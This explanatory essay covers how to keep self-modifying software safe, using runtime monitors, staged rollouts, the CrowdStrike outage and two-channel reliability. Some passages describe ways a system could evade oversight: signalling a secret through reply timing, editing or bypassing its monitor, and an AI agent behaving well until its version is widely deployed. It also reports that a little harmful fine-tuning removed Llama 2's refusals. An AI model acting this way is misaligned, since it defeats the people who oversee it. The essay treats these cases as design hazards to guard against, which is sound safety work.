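`run d to obtain p; if p ≥ 0 then c := p else run D`

D is the original routine, which sells a seat only if one is free. If p is at or above zero, so is the new count. Otherwise D runs, and the four-line proof shows that it keeps the count at or above zero. Neither case depends on the code of d, so the program can replace d any number of times without a new proof. However, d must not be able to write to c or overwrite the fixed code, and a timer has to start D if d runs too long. The check also covers only the stated condition, so it would accept a proposed count of 500 for a full train.

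Lui Sha described a general form of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, characterizes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It works in four steps:

1. The complex, changing component proposes an action.
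2. The monitor tests whether a simple fallback could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the system carries out the action.
4. If not, the fallback takes over.

The monitor also controls when to switch back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it can do this only when the system is safe and stable. The architecture suits self-modifying software because engineers designed it for a similar purpose. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running.

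*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified BubbleSort, a simple but slow program, and want to use a faster one that they cannot verify. They isolate the two programs from each other and add a verified component that lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. If the fast program finishes on time, the component checks that the items are in order. If the fast program is late or the order is wrong, BubbleSort sorts the items.

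The result is always correct, whatever the fast program is, and Sha points out that even a person could take its place. Checking a million items takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them with BubbleSort may take 500 billion, so a bad replacement can make the system very slow.

A monitor for a vehicle or an aircraft can usually test only whether the fallback controller could still keep control after a command, not whether the command is correct. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777 has complex flight-control software written specially for it and a simpler second controller based on the Boeing 747's, a design in use for more than 25 years. The complex software should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the simpler controller can fly it stably.

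### A braking monitor

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (m/s) towards a stationary obstacle. Its driving software changes itself, but its monitor and emergency brake do not. The brake slows the car by 5 m/s every second and takes effect half a second after the monitor hands over. For a speed v, a delay t and a braking rate a, the stopping distance is:

`v × t + v² / (2 × a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres`

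The monitor must therefore hand over before the gap falls below 50 metres. If it checks ten times a second, it also has to allow for the distance the car covers before the next check, which depends on the proposed action:

| Proposed action for the next tenth of a second | Gap needed now |
|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 52.0 metres |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 52.9 metres |

At a gap of 52.5 metres, the monitor would let the car keep its speed but not accelerate.

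The condition "the gap is at least the stopping distance" is an invariant. Every action the monitor accepts preserves it until the next check, and when the monitor rejects an action, the brake can still stop the car in time. The proof covers only the monitor and the brake, so it remains valid when the driving software changes.

A change can still make one of the proof's assumptions false. If a new version used so much of the processor's time that the delay rose to one second, the car would need 60 metres. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify three properties of such a system:

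- Faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback.
- The monitor and the fallback always run on time.
- The fallback works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have planned for.

A better fallback gives the changing component more freedom. With an emergency brake that slowed the car at 8 m/s², the monitor could wait until the gap was 35 metres before intervening. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that switches between several fallbacks according to the situation, to enlarge the range of conditions in which the unverified controller may act. In the paper's tests, the system stayed safe despite deliberately introduced faults.

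### Checking the assumption about the brakes

The 50-metre rule fails on ice. If the brakes can slow the car at only 1 m/s², it needs 210 metres to stop. A monitor that handed over control at 50 metres would follow the rule exactly, but the car would still hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, address this gap between model and world with a method that derives a second kind of monitor from a verified model. Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x, and the controller adjusts the flow at least every ε seconds. The model limits the net inflow f to:

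`f ≤ (m − x) / ε`

If a 100-litre tank contains 99.5 litres and the controller adjusts the flow every second, the flow must not exceed 0.5 litres per second. The ModelPlex monitor checks that the controller has chosen a flow within this limit and that the water level then changes as the model predicts. If the controller chose 0.2 litres per second and the tank gained 0.4 litres in a second, water would be entering in some way that the model leaves out. The proof about the model would no longer apply to the tank, so the monitor would start a fallback, such as draining the tank. ModelPlex also generates a proof that the monitor tests the right conditions.

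A similar monitor for the car would compare the car's speed at successive checks. With the brakes fully on, the speed should fall by 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, but on ice it would fall by only 0.1 m/s. The monitor would detect the difference almost at once, but by then the car would be less than 40 metres from the obstacle and could not stop in time.

The assumption therefore needs checking before an emergency. The car could brake gently from time to time, at 2 m/s² for example. If it slowed as expected, the monitor could rely on at least that rate and require a gap of 110 metres. If it did not, the car would have to slow down until it could stop on ice within the available gap, which means about 9.5 m/s for a gap of 50 metres.

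This still leaves a risk, because the road ahead may be more slippery than the road where the car tested its brakes. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system can differ from the model without limit. Their guarantee holds only if the difference has a known bound. Without that bound, the monitor can only start the fallback as early as possible.

### A robot that learns while it walks

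*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) tests a Simplex-style system on a four-legged robot whose controller is a neural network that keeps learning while in use. The fallback controller is based on a physical model of the robot.

The monitor switches control from the network to the fallback when the robot reaches the edge of an inner region, well inside the true safety limits. The space between the two boundaries allows for delays in sensing, computing and movement. The fallback then uses the latest sensor readings to update its physical model, calculates how to bring the robot back into the inner region, and returns control to the network. The network also learns from records of these interventions.

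Each learning episode on the real robot lasted 15 seconds. To find out what the network had learned, Mao and colleagues switched off the fallback in episodes 1 and 20. By episode 20, after about 300 seconds, the network could keep the robot safe without the fallback. In demonstrations with the fallback on, the robot also stayed safe when people kicked it, pushed it from the side or dropped a load of about four pounds on its back.

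The researchers then compared several designs in a simulator, on uneven ground with unexpected ice. Two learning controllers without a fallback failed: one robot fell and the other hit an obstacle. The designs with a fallback gave these results:

| Design | Result | Travel time | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run-time assurance design | Fell | | |
| Neural Simplex, another earlier design | Hit an obstacle | | |
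| New fallback alone | Completed the course | 55.5 seconds | 26.8 kilojoules |
| Learning controller with the new fallback | Completed the course | 45.3 seconds | 21.7 kilojoules |

Mao and colleagues criticize earlier designs for assuming that the fallback is always safe. It may not be when the ground differs greatly from the model of it, as with the car's brakes on ice. Their own safety proof also assumes a limit on the model's error, so they added a mechanism that estimates the error during use and adjusts the fallback's actions if the error becomes too large.

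The combined system was about 18% faster than the fallback alone, which suggests that learning can improve performance while a fallback provides safety. But the comparison includes only one outcome for each design, so it does not show how often any of them would fail.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

The braking monitor works because the gap falls below the stopping distance at a definite moment. Some requirements have no such moment. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. He showed that they can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

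1. The rule applies to each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If part of a run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. Once the program has read one, the monitor stops it the next time it tries to send a message.

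The table applies the conditions to the booking program:

| Requirement | Can a monitor of this kind enforce it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The seat count never goes below zero | Yes | |
| Every customer eventually gets an answer | No, because after any wait the answer might still come | Every customer gets an answer within five seconds |
| The program's messages reveal nothing about a secret file | No, because this depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different | The program sends no messages after reading the file |

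A program breaks the five-second rule at a definite moment, but stopping it just before the deadline leaves the customer without an answer. The system also needs a fallback that can reply, for example by asking the customer to try again. Later researchers proved that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

A monitor can keep the booking program safe even if a self-made change has left it useless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend also tracking less critical conditions that give early warning. If a self-driving car had to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, for instance, frequent violations would suggest a problem before anyone was hurt. For self-modifying software, a useful measure would be how often the fallback takes over. If that rose from twice to 40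 times a day after a change, engineers would have a reason to restore the previous version.

### Monitors that depend on AI perception

The braking monitor also has to measure the gap correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such measurement is often the hardest part, because a monitor for an AI system may itself need AI to interpret its surroundings. In their comparison, an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a fixed block of airspace can check its position with a conventional navigation system, which engineers can verify by established methods. A self-driving car, however, has to recognize pedestrians, vehicles and road signs, which usually requires machine learning. Engineers can prove that the car's monitor calculates stopping distances correctly, but the calculation doesn't help if the perception system has missed a pedestrian.

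In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 20 m/s, a car covers 112 metres in that time, more than twice the stopping distance in the example above. But the perception system classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", and later as a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the system never correctly predicted her path.

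Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several ways to reduce the trust placed in perception:

| Method | How it helps | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the task | A shuttle bus on its own track does not have to interpret other traffic | The bus can serve fewer places |
| Restrict where the system may operate | Driving on a motorway is easier than driving in a city | The system must reliably detect when it leaves the permitted conditions |
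| Give the monitor a simpler perception system | It can treat everything ahead as an obstacle, without identifying it | Disagreements with the main system can cause false alarms |
| Combine several different perception systems | One may detect what another misses | A difficult scene may defeat all of them |
| Add an emergency brake that uses no machine learning | Engineers can verify it by established methods | It brakes abruptly and prevents only some kinds of accident |

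They favour combining these methods in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps conditions within safe limits, and a verified shutdown system. In a car, the upper layers could use AI, with the verified emergency brake as the last layer. The upper layers would not have to be extremely reliable, because they would only need to keep emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

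For example, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car violently. A middle layer that also treated the box as an unknown obstruction could change lanes earlier and avoid the emergency stop.

The emergency brake still has to detect every danger the other layers miss. Bloomfield and Rushby report that existing automatic brakes are somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions in tests by the American Automobile Association. An AI agent that works with text may have no equivalent of the brake. A conventional program can block every email, but deciding whether a particular email discloses a secret may require another language model.

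### Systems more capable than their monitors

Bukatin's concern that running a more capable version may reveal its faults too late applies to monitors as well as to tests. It is a strong objection to monitors that detect harm after it has happened, but a weaker one when every action must first pass a simple check, because the monitor then does not have to be as capable as the system it controls. Sha's fast sorting program could not get a wrongly sorted list past the check, however intelligent it was. Such a monitor needs protection from the system and a chance to stop harmful actions.

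Protection means keeping the monitor and the fallback outside the part that the system can modify. Sha and his colleagues planned to build the fallback into a hardware chip so that faults in the operating system could not affect it. The outputs must also pass through the monitor. If an agent can edit the monitor, or reach the network without going through it, the proof about the monitor no longer guarantees limits on what the agent can do.

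The monitor must also act while the fallback can still prevent the harm. If the booking program reserves the wrong seat, the company can cancel the reservation later. A payment to a stranger's account may be impossible to recover, so the system should hold it until the check is complete. The faster a system can do harm, the earlier the monitor has to intervene. At 40 m/s, the car in the braking example would need 180 metres to stop, more than three times the distance it needs at 20 m/s.

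Some systems also have no safe fallback as simple as stopping a car. An aircraft has to keep flying, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Designers would have to divide such work into steps that the fallback can finish or undo.

Even with these precautions, a capable system might do harm through actions that each pass the test. Suppose the monitor forbids the booking program from including anything from a secret file in its replies to customers. The program could answer slightly faster to signal a 1 and slightly slower to signal a 0, and so leak the whole file in replies that contain nothing forbidden. Designers could prevent this by making the monitor release every reply after the same delay, but only if they thought of timing in advance.

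## Introducing changes gradually

A monitor can stop only the kinds of harm that its designers thought of. Introducing a change gradually also limits the harm from faults nobody foresaw, because fewer tasks depend on the new version while those faults are still unknown.

Bukatin conjectures that a self-modifying system can maintain its invariants more easily when changes are small and continuous, especially if the system can control how fast it phases in the most disruptive ones. One reason is that a slightly different successor is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage over the present version, which leaves time to contain it until its properties are clearer. The other is that people can often reason more easily about a small difference than about an arbitrary new design. He calls the claim "rather obvious in retrospect" but gives no proof or measurements.

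### Ways to slow a change down

Some of Bukatin's methods work for ordinary software:

- **Slow clocks.** A new component runs slowly at first and speeds up as confidence in it grows. Suppose the booking program adds a routine that can cancel 600 unpaid reservations an hour. If operators limit it to ten an hour at first, a faulty version can cancel at most ten valid reservations before staff have had an hour to notice.
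- **A few instances first.** When many copies of a program are running, operators can change a few of them and leave the rest alone.
- **Unchanged old instances.** Some copies from earlier generations keep running indefinitely. Bukatin suggests this to preserve diversity, but these copies also show how the old version would have handled today's work.

Neural systems allow finer control. An ordinary program cannot carry out 10% of an instruction, but the parts of a dataflow matrix machine exchange streams of numbers or larger objects that can be added together and multiplied by a number. Designers can therefore scale down the output of a new part by a factor α:

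`total output = output of the old parts + α × output of the new part`

At α = 0 the new part has no effect, and designers can raise α towards 1 as they gain confidence. They can also scale down the new part's weights. Bukatin treats every unused connection in the machine as already present with a weight of zero, so designers can add a connection gradually by moving its weight away from zero in small steps.

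The effect stops being gradual when the system turns its output into a decision. Suppose the booking program rejects a request as fraudulent when its score exceeds 0.5. For one customer the old parts give 0.48 and the new part gives 0.4, so the program accepts the request until α exceeds 0.05, then rejects it. The total number of rejections may still rise slowly, even though the decision for this customer changes abruptly.

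### A staged rollout

In a staged rollout, operators put a new version into a small share of instances and widen its use as evidence comes in. Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of an agent, and each handles 50 tasks an hour. The table compares a fault that makes 1 task in 1,000 fail with a much rarer one:

| Instances changed | Tasks per hour | Fault in 1 task in 1,000 | Fault in 1 task in 1,000,000 |
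|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 5 failures an hour | One failure every 200 hours |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 failures an hour | One failure every 20 hours |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 500 failures an hour | One failure every 2 hours |

With 100 instances changed, the common fault should cause about five failures in the first hour instead of 500, and the chance that it causes none is about 0.7%. Operators who can recognize a failure will therefore almost certainly see one in that hour. The rarer fault has only about an 11% chance of appearing in the first day. By the 3/n rule, a day without failures at this stage shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 40,000.

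Detection takes longer if the old version also fails sometimes. If it fails on 2 tasks in 1,000, the 100 changed instances will produce about 15 failures an hour instead of 10, a difference that chance could explain. After ten hours, about 150 failures instead of 100 would be convincing evidence that the new version fails more often. The unchanged instances provide the comparison, as long as they receive the same kinds of task.

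Some faults can pass every early stage:

- **Faults that act late.** Suppose a new version gradually uses up memory and crashes after ten days. A three-day first stage reveals nothing. If operators then update the other instances, the first 100 will still crash three days before the rest, which gives some warning. A fault that depends on the calendar date gives none, because it affects all instances at once.
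- **Faults that depend on how many instances have changed.** Suppose each new instance sends two requests to a shared database where the old one sent one. With 100 instances changed, the load rises by 1%. If the database can handle 50% more than its normal load, it fails only after half the instances have changed.
- **Faults that an agent hides.** An AI agent that could find out how widely its version was in use might behave well until most instances ran it.

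A staged rollout can also cause faults, because old and new versions have to work side by side. For example, the new version might save bookings in a format that the old one cannot read.

Introducing changes in stages also takes time. If a system changed itself every hour and each change took three days to reach all instances, 72 changes would be at different stages at once, and operators could not easily tell which one had caused a failure. They would have to make the system change itself less often or combine its changes into larger ones, which are harder to reason about.

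### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new sensor code in stages, first on its own machines and then to early adopters, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage its content updates, which define the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for. These updates contained configuration data, not code, and CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of them a day, according to CRN's *‘More Oversight’ Now In Place To Prevent Repeat Of Massive IT Outage*.

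An automatic gate, the Content Validator, checked each content update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how a faulty one got through:

1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor introduced a type of content update. Its definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests, and four updates of this type in March and April, accepted any value in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never had to read that field, and the mismatch did no harm.
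3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update that required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and accepted it.
4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed the memory error from crash reports. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

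The validator's check relied on a false assumption about the system that would use the data, an error similar to the one behind the Ariane 5 accident. The update would also have passed a formal proof based on the same definition. The four earlier updates were weak evidence because none had used the 21st field.

Staging would very probably have exposed this fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

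CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and begun testing every content update, not just the first of each type. It now releases content updates to successively larger groups of machines, called rings, and collects data from each ring before moving to the next. The company's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode by itself, and that customers can keep their machines on a particular content version. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that security companies in its partner programme must now release updates in rings and monitor the results.

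CrowdStrike designed content updates to respond quickly to new attacks, so each waiting period leaves the later rings without the newest protection. Waiting has the same drawback for a self-modifying system when a change repairs a dangerous fault in the version in use.

### Small changes that add up

Reaching the same end point in smaller steps takes more steps, so gradual change reduces the total risk only if the risk per step falls faster than the size of the step. Suppose that making a change all at once carries a 10% risk of serious failure, and that the designers divide it into ten equal steps:

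| How risk depends on the size of a step | Risk per step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 1% | About 10% |
| In proportion to the square of its size | 0.1% | About 1% |
| Not at all, because each release carries a 2% risk of its own | 2% | About 18% |

Bukatin recognizes part of this problem. He wants the chance of a drastic failure at each step to fall quickly enough as the system improves that the total risk stays low. Introducing changes gradually can help keep it low even if each step is no safer, because operators may detect a bad step and stop before taking the next.

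His argument that no successor will have an overwhelming advantage applies to neighbouring versions. If each change makes a system 1% faster, then after 70 changes it is twice as fast as an old instance that operators left unchanged. A monitor or human reviewer that could keep up with the first version may not keep up with the last. To notice gradual changes in speed or quality, testers need to compare each new version with a fixed early one as well as with the previous one.

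### Small edits with large effects

The length of a source code edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing `c > 0` to `c >= 0` in the booking routine adds one character and lets the program sell a seat on a full train. Renaming every variable may alter hundreds of lines without changing the program's behaviour.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the relation more carefully for neural networks, using four open language models with seven or eight billion weights. The researchers moved each model's weights by increasing distances in random directions and counted how many of 80 harmful requests it failed to refuse. Small movements left the models as safe as before, but beyond a certain distance their safety collapsed almost all at once, while their general abilities declined gradually. Tests of ability during a slow change might therefore give no warning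 that safety was about to fail.

Training moves weights in a chosen direction, which can do much more damage than moving them in a random one. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2, one of the four models, on ten harmful examples, going through them five times. It then answered 85.2% of the 520 harmful requests in a larger test, up from 0.2%. When they trained it on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples together, the share stayed at 0.2%, so the content of the training data mattered more than the amount.

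*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a guaranteed minimum level of safety from the distance between the old and new weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, statistical tests supported an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was present in every weight. A standard theorem about such noise then gives a bound for any change of length d, where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point:

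`average safety score with noise ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d / 0.003)`

The bound falls to 0.5 when d is only about 0.004. The random noise has a length of about 250, because it affects so many weights. The model therefore tolerates large random changes, but the theorem guarantees very little about a change that someone, or the system itself, has chosen. Most chosen changes are probably much less harmful than the worst case the theorem allows.

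A better measure of size may be how much the model's answers change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for the measure that best predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. The most successful was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability that the old model, π₀, and the new model, π, give to each possible answer y:

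`KL = sum over all y of π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y))`

If the old model chooses each of two answers half the time, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this divergence over examples of the new task.

The researchers first taught a small network to recognize digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and the network sometimes forgot a lot after its weights changed only slightly. In experiments with language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

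*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation. Across its models, training methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in that loss.

These results support a qualified version of Bukatin's conjecture: small changes in behaviour are a better sign of safety than small changes in code or weights. But an average over sample inputs can hide a rare, serious change. If a new version answered every ordinary question as before but revealed customers' card numbers when someone typed a particular phrase, its average divergence would be close to zero.

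### Undoing a change

Gradual introduction is most useful if operators can return to the old version when they find a fault. This rollback stops the new version from doing more harm but does not undo the harm already done. After CrowdStrike withdrew its update, machines that came online later were safe, but those that had crashed still needed repair. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them manually and sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), it took until 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal, for about 99% of its Windows sensors to be online again.

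Restoring a proved program does not necessarily restore its invariant either. Suppose the booking program installs the routine without the test for free seats, sells one seat too many, and then goes back to the original routine, D. The count is now −1, and the proof of D no longer applies because it assumes that the count is at least zero when D starts. D sells no more seats, but it leaves the count at −1, and two customers still hold tickets for the same seat. Someone has to correct the count and find one of the customers another seat.

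A rollback is a live update in which the old code takes over data that the new code has written. It can fail for the same reasons as any other update, so operators need to test it before they release the new version. They can make rollback easier by keeping a copy of the old data and a record of every action since the change, but they cannot take back an email a customer has read or a secret the new version has disclosed. A cautious rollout would delay irreversible actions, or require a person to approve them, until the new version had passed its early stages.

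## Combining proofs with other evidence

Tests, monitors and staged rollouts can each catch faults that a proof misses, so a cautious designer would use several together. The combination gives less protection the more often its parts fail at the same time.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions process each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input about 3 times in a million. The idea dates from 1978. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many versions again because language models make them cheap to produce.

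In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

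Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. Given these failure rates, independent programs would have produced about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. There were 1,255:

| Versions that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

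The same counts show that redundancy still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 702 of the million inputs. In a group of three versions chosen at random, two or more failed together on about 37. That is a large improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been about one.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and versions from different universities also shared failures. They warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students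 had little professional experience.

Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 booking request in 100 is difficult, and that each of two versions fails on a tenth of the difficult requests and on no others. Each version then has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and independence would predict a joint failure on 1 request in a million. But both versions receive the same difficult requests, so they fail together on 1 in 10,000:

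`1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000`

Versions written by the same language model may share even more faults than the students' programs did. In the *FCP* tests, two separate formalizations of a request about gift cards contained the same misinterpretation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently in the most critical systems, where the required failure rates are extremely low.

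### A complex channel and a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that when engineers pair a complex component, or channel, with one so simple that it may have no faults, they can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the two channels fail independently.

Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is faultless, so it was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

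Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is in use. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the system must act. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so it cannot fail if the simple channel is perfect.
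2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel: it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. The system then fails only when the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
4. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing the answer therefore gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

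`P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B`

Two ordinary channels do not allow step 4, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is a hard one.

The booking program could use this arrangement by requiring both its self-modifying routine and a fixed check to accept a request before it sells a ticket. The check accepts a request only if c is above zero, and then lowers c by one. The program therefore oversells a full train only if both accept the request.

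Suppose the routine wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 requests for a full train, and the probability that the check is imperfect is 1 in 1,000. The bound is 1 in 10 million. The routine then rewrites itself, and the testers have time for only 300 trials. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure support a rate of about 1 in 100, so the bound rises to 1 in 100,000.

The 3/n rule gives only 95% confidence. Littlewood and Povyakalo showed that engineers can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", as Littlewood and Rushby report. If they are 95% confident in the routine's figure and 90% confident in the check's, they can be at least 85% confident in the product.

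Even if the new routine accepted every request, the bound would be p_B, or 1 in 1,000. This is the probability that the check has a fault, not the fraction of requests on which it fails. Like the risk that a proof system's axioms are false, it does not grow with the number of rewrites.

### What both channels have in common

The product leaves out causes that would defeat both channels at once, such as a wrong requirement or a shared sensor. Littlewood and Rushby cover these with an extra term, C:

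`P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B`

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, a limit that British nuclear assessors also use. In the example, this term is 100 times the original product:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the routine | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability that the check is imperfect | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
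| Product | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Product plus common causes | About 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The change therefore doubles the total risk, although it multiplies the product by 100. Before the change, testing the routine more would have barely reduced the risk. Engineers would have done better to look for causes of failure that the two channels share.

An Airbus A340 had this kind of failure on 8 February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. Both had known faults, and the one it chose could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood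 and Rushby trace both the loss of the pumps and the ignored alarm to the same mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer.

For self-modifying software, the formula depends on these assumptions:

- Either channel can stop a harmful action without the other's help.
- The property that the simple channel protects is the right one.
- No change alters the simple channel or makes an assumption behind it false.
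- The tests of the complex channel resemble the demands that it will meet after the change.
- C is large enough to cover every reason for doubting both channels at once.

The formula also covers only failures to act. Because either channel can refuse a sale, the pair may refuse more valid sales than the routine would alone. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of unnecessary actions separately, since a needless reactor shutdown is expensive even when it is safe.

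### One change in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) points out that such an argument is useful only under the conditions and assumptions it was made for, and recommends adapting it continually as those conditions change.

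To make this possible, engineers can record the assumption behind each piece of evidence. When someone proposes a change, they go through the assumptions and redo the parts whose assumptions no longer hold. Suppose that the booking agent wants to start selling group tickets, so that one request can cover up to eight seats:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
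| The check never lets c fall below zero | A machine-checked proof | No other code writes to c | Keep the proof, but confirm that the new code cannot write to c |
| c is the number of free seats | A nightly comparison with the tickets sold | Each request takes one seat | Replace the check, because the assumption is now false |
| The routine wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests for full trains | 30,000 trials without a failure | The trials resemble current requests | Test again, with group requests included |
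| Operators can restore the previous version | A rehearsed rollback | The old version can read the new data | Rehearse again, using group tickets |

The second row shows the dangerous case. If one seat is left and a family of eight asks for tickets, the check passes because c is above zero, and the sale lowers c to zero. Eight people now have tickets for one seat. The count never went below zero, so the old proof is still valid, and a gate that required only that proof would accept the change.

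The new check needs to know the number of seats requested, k:

`if 1 ≤ k and k ≤ c then c := c − k else refuse`

This keeps c at or above zero, and the proof is about as short as the old one. Without the condition 1 ≤ k, a request for −8 seats would add eight free seats to the count. The proof of c ≥ 0 would not reveal this mistake, because the higher count is also at or above zero. Until the new check is in place, engineers have to treat the old one as imperfect for group requests. They can then rely only on the routine's own failure rate, which is about 1 in 100 after 300 trials.

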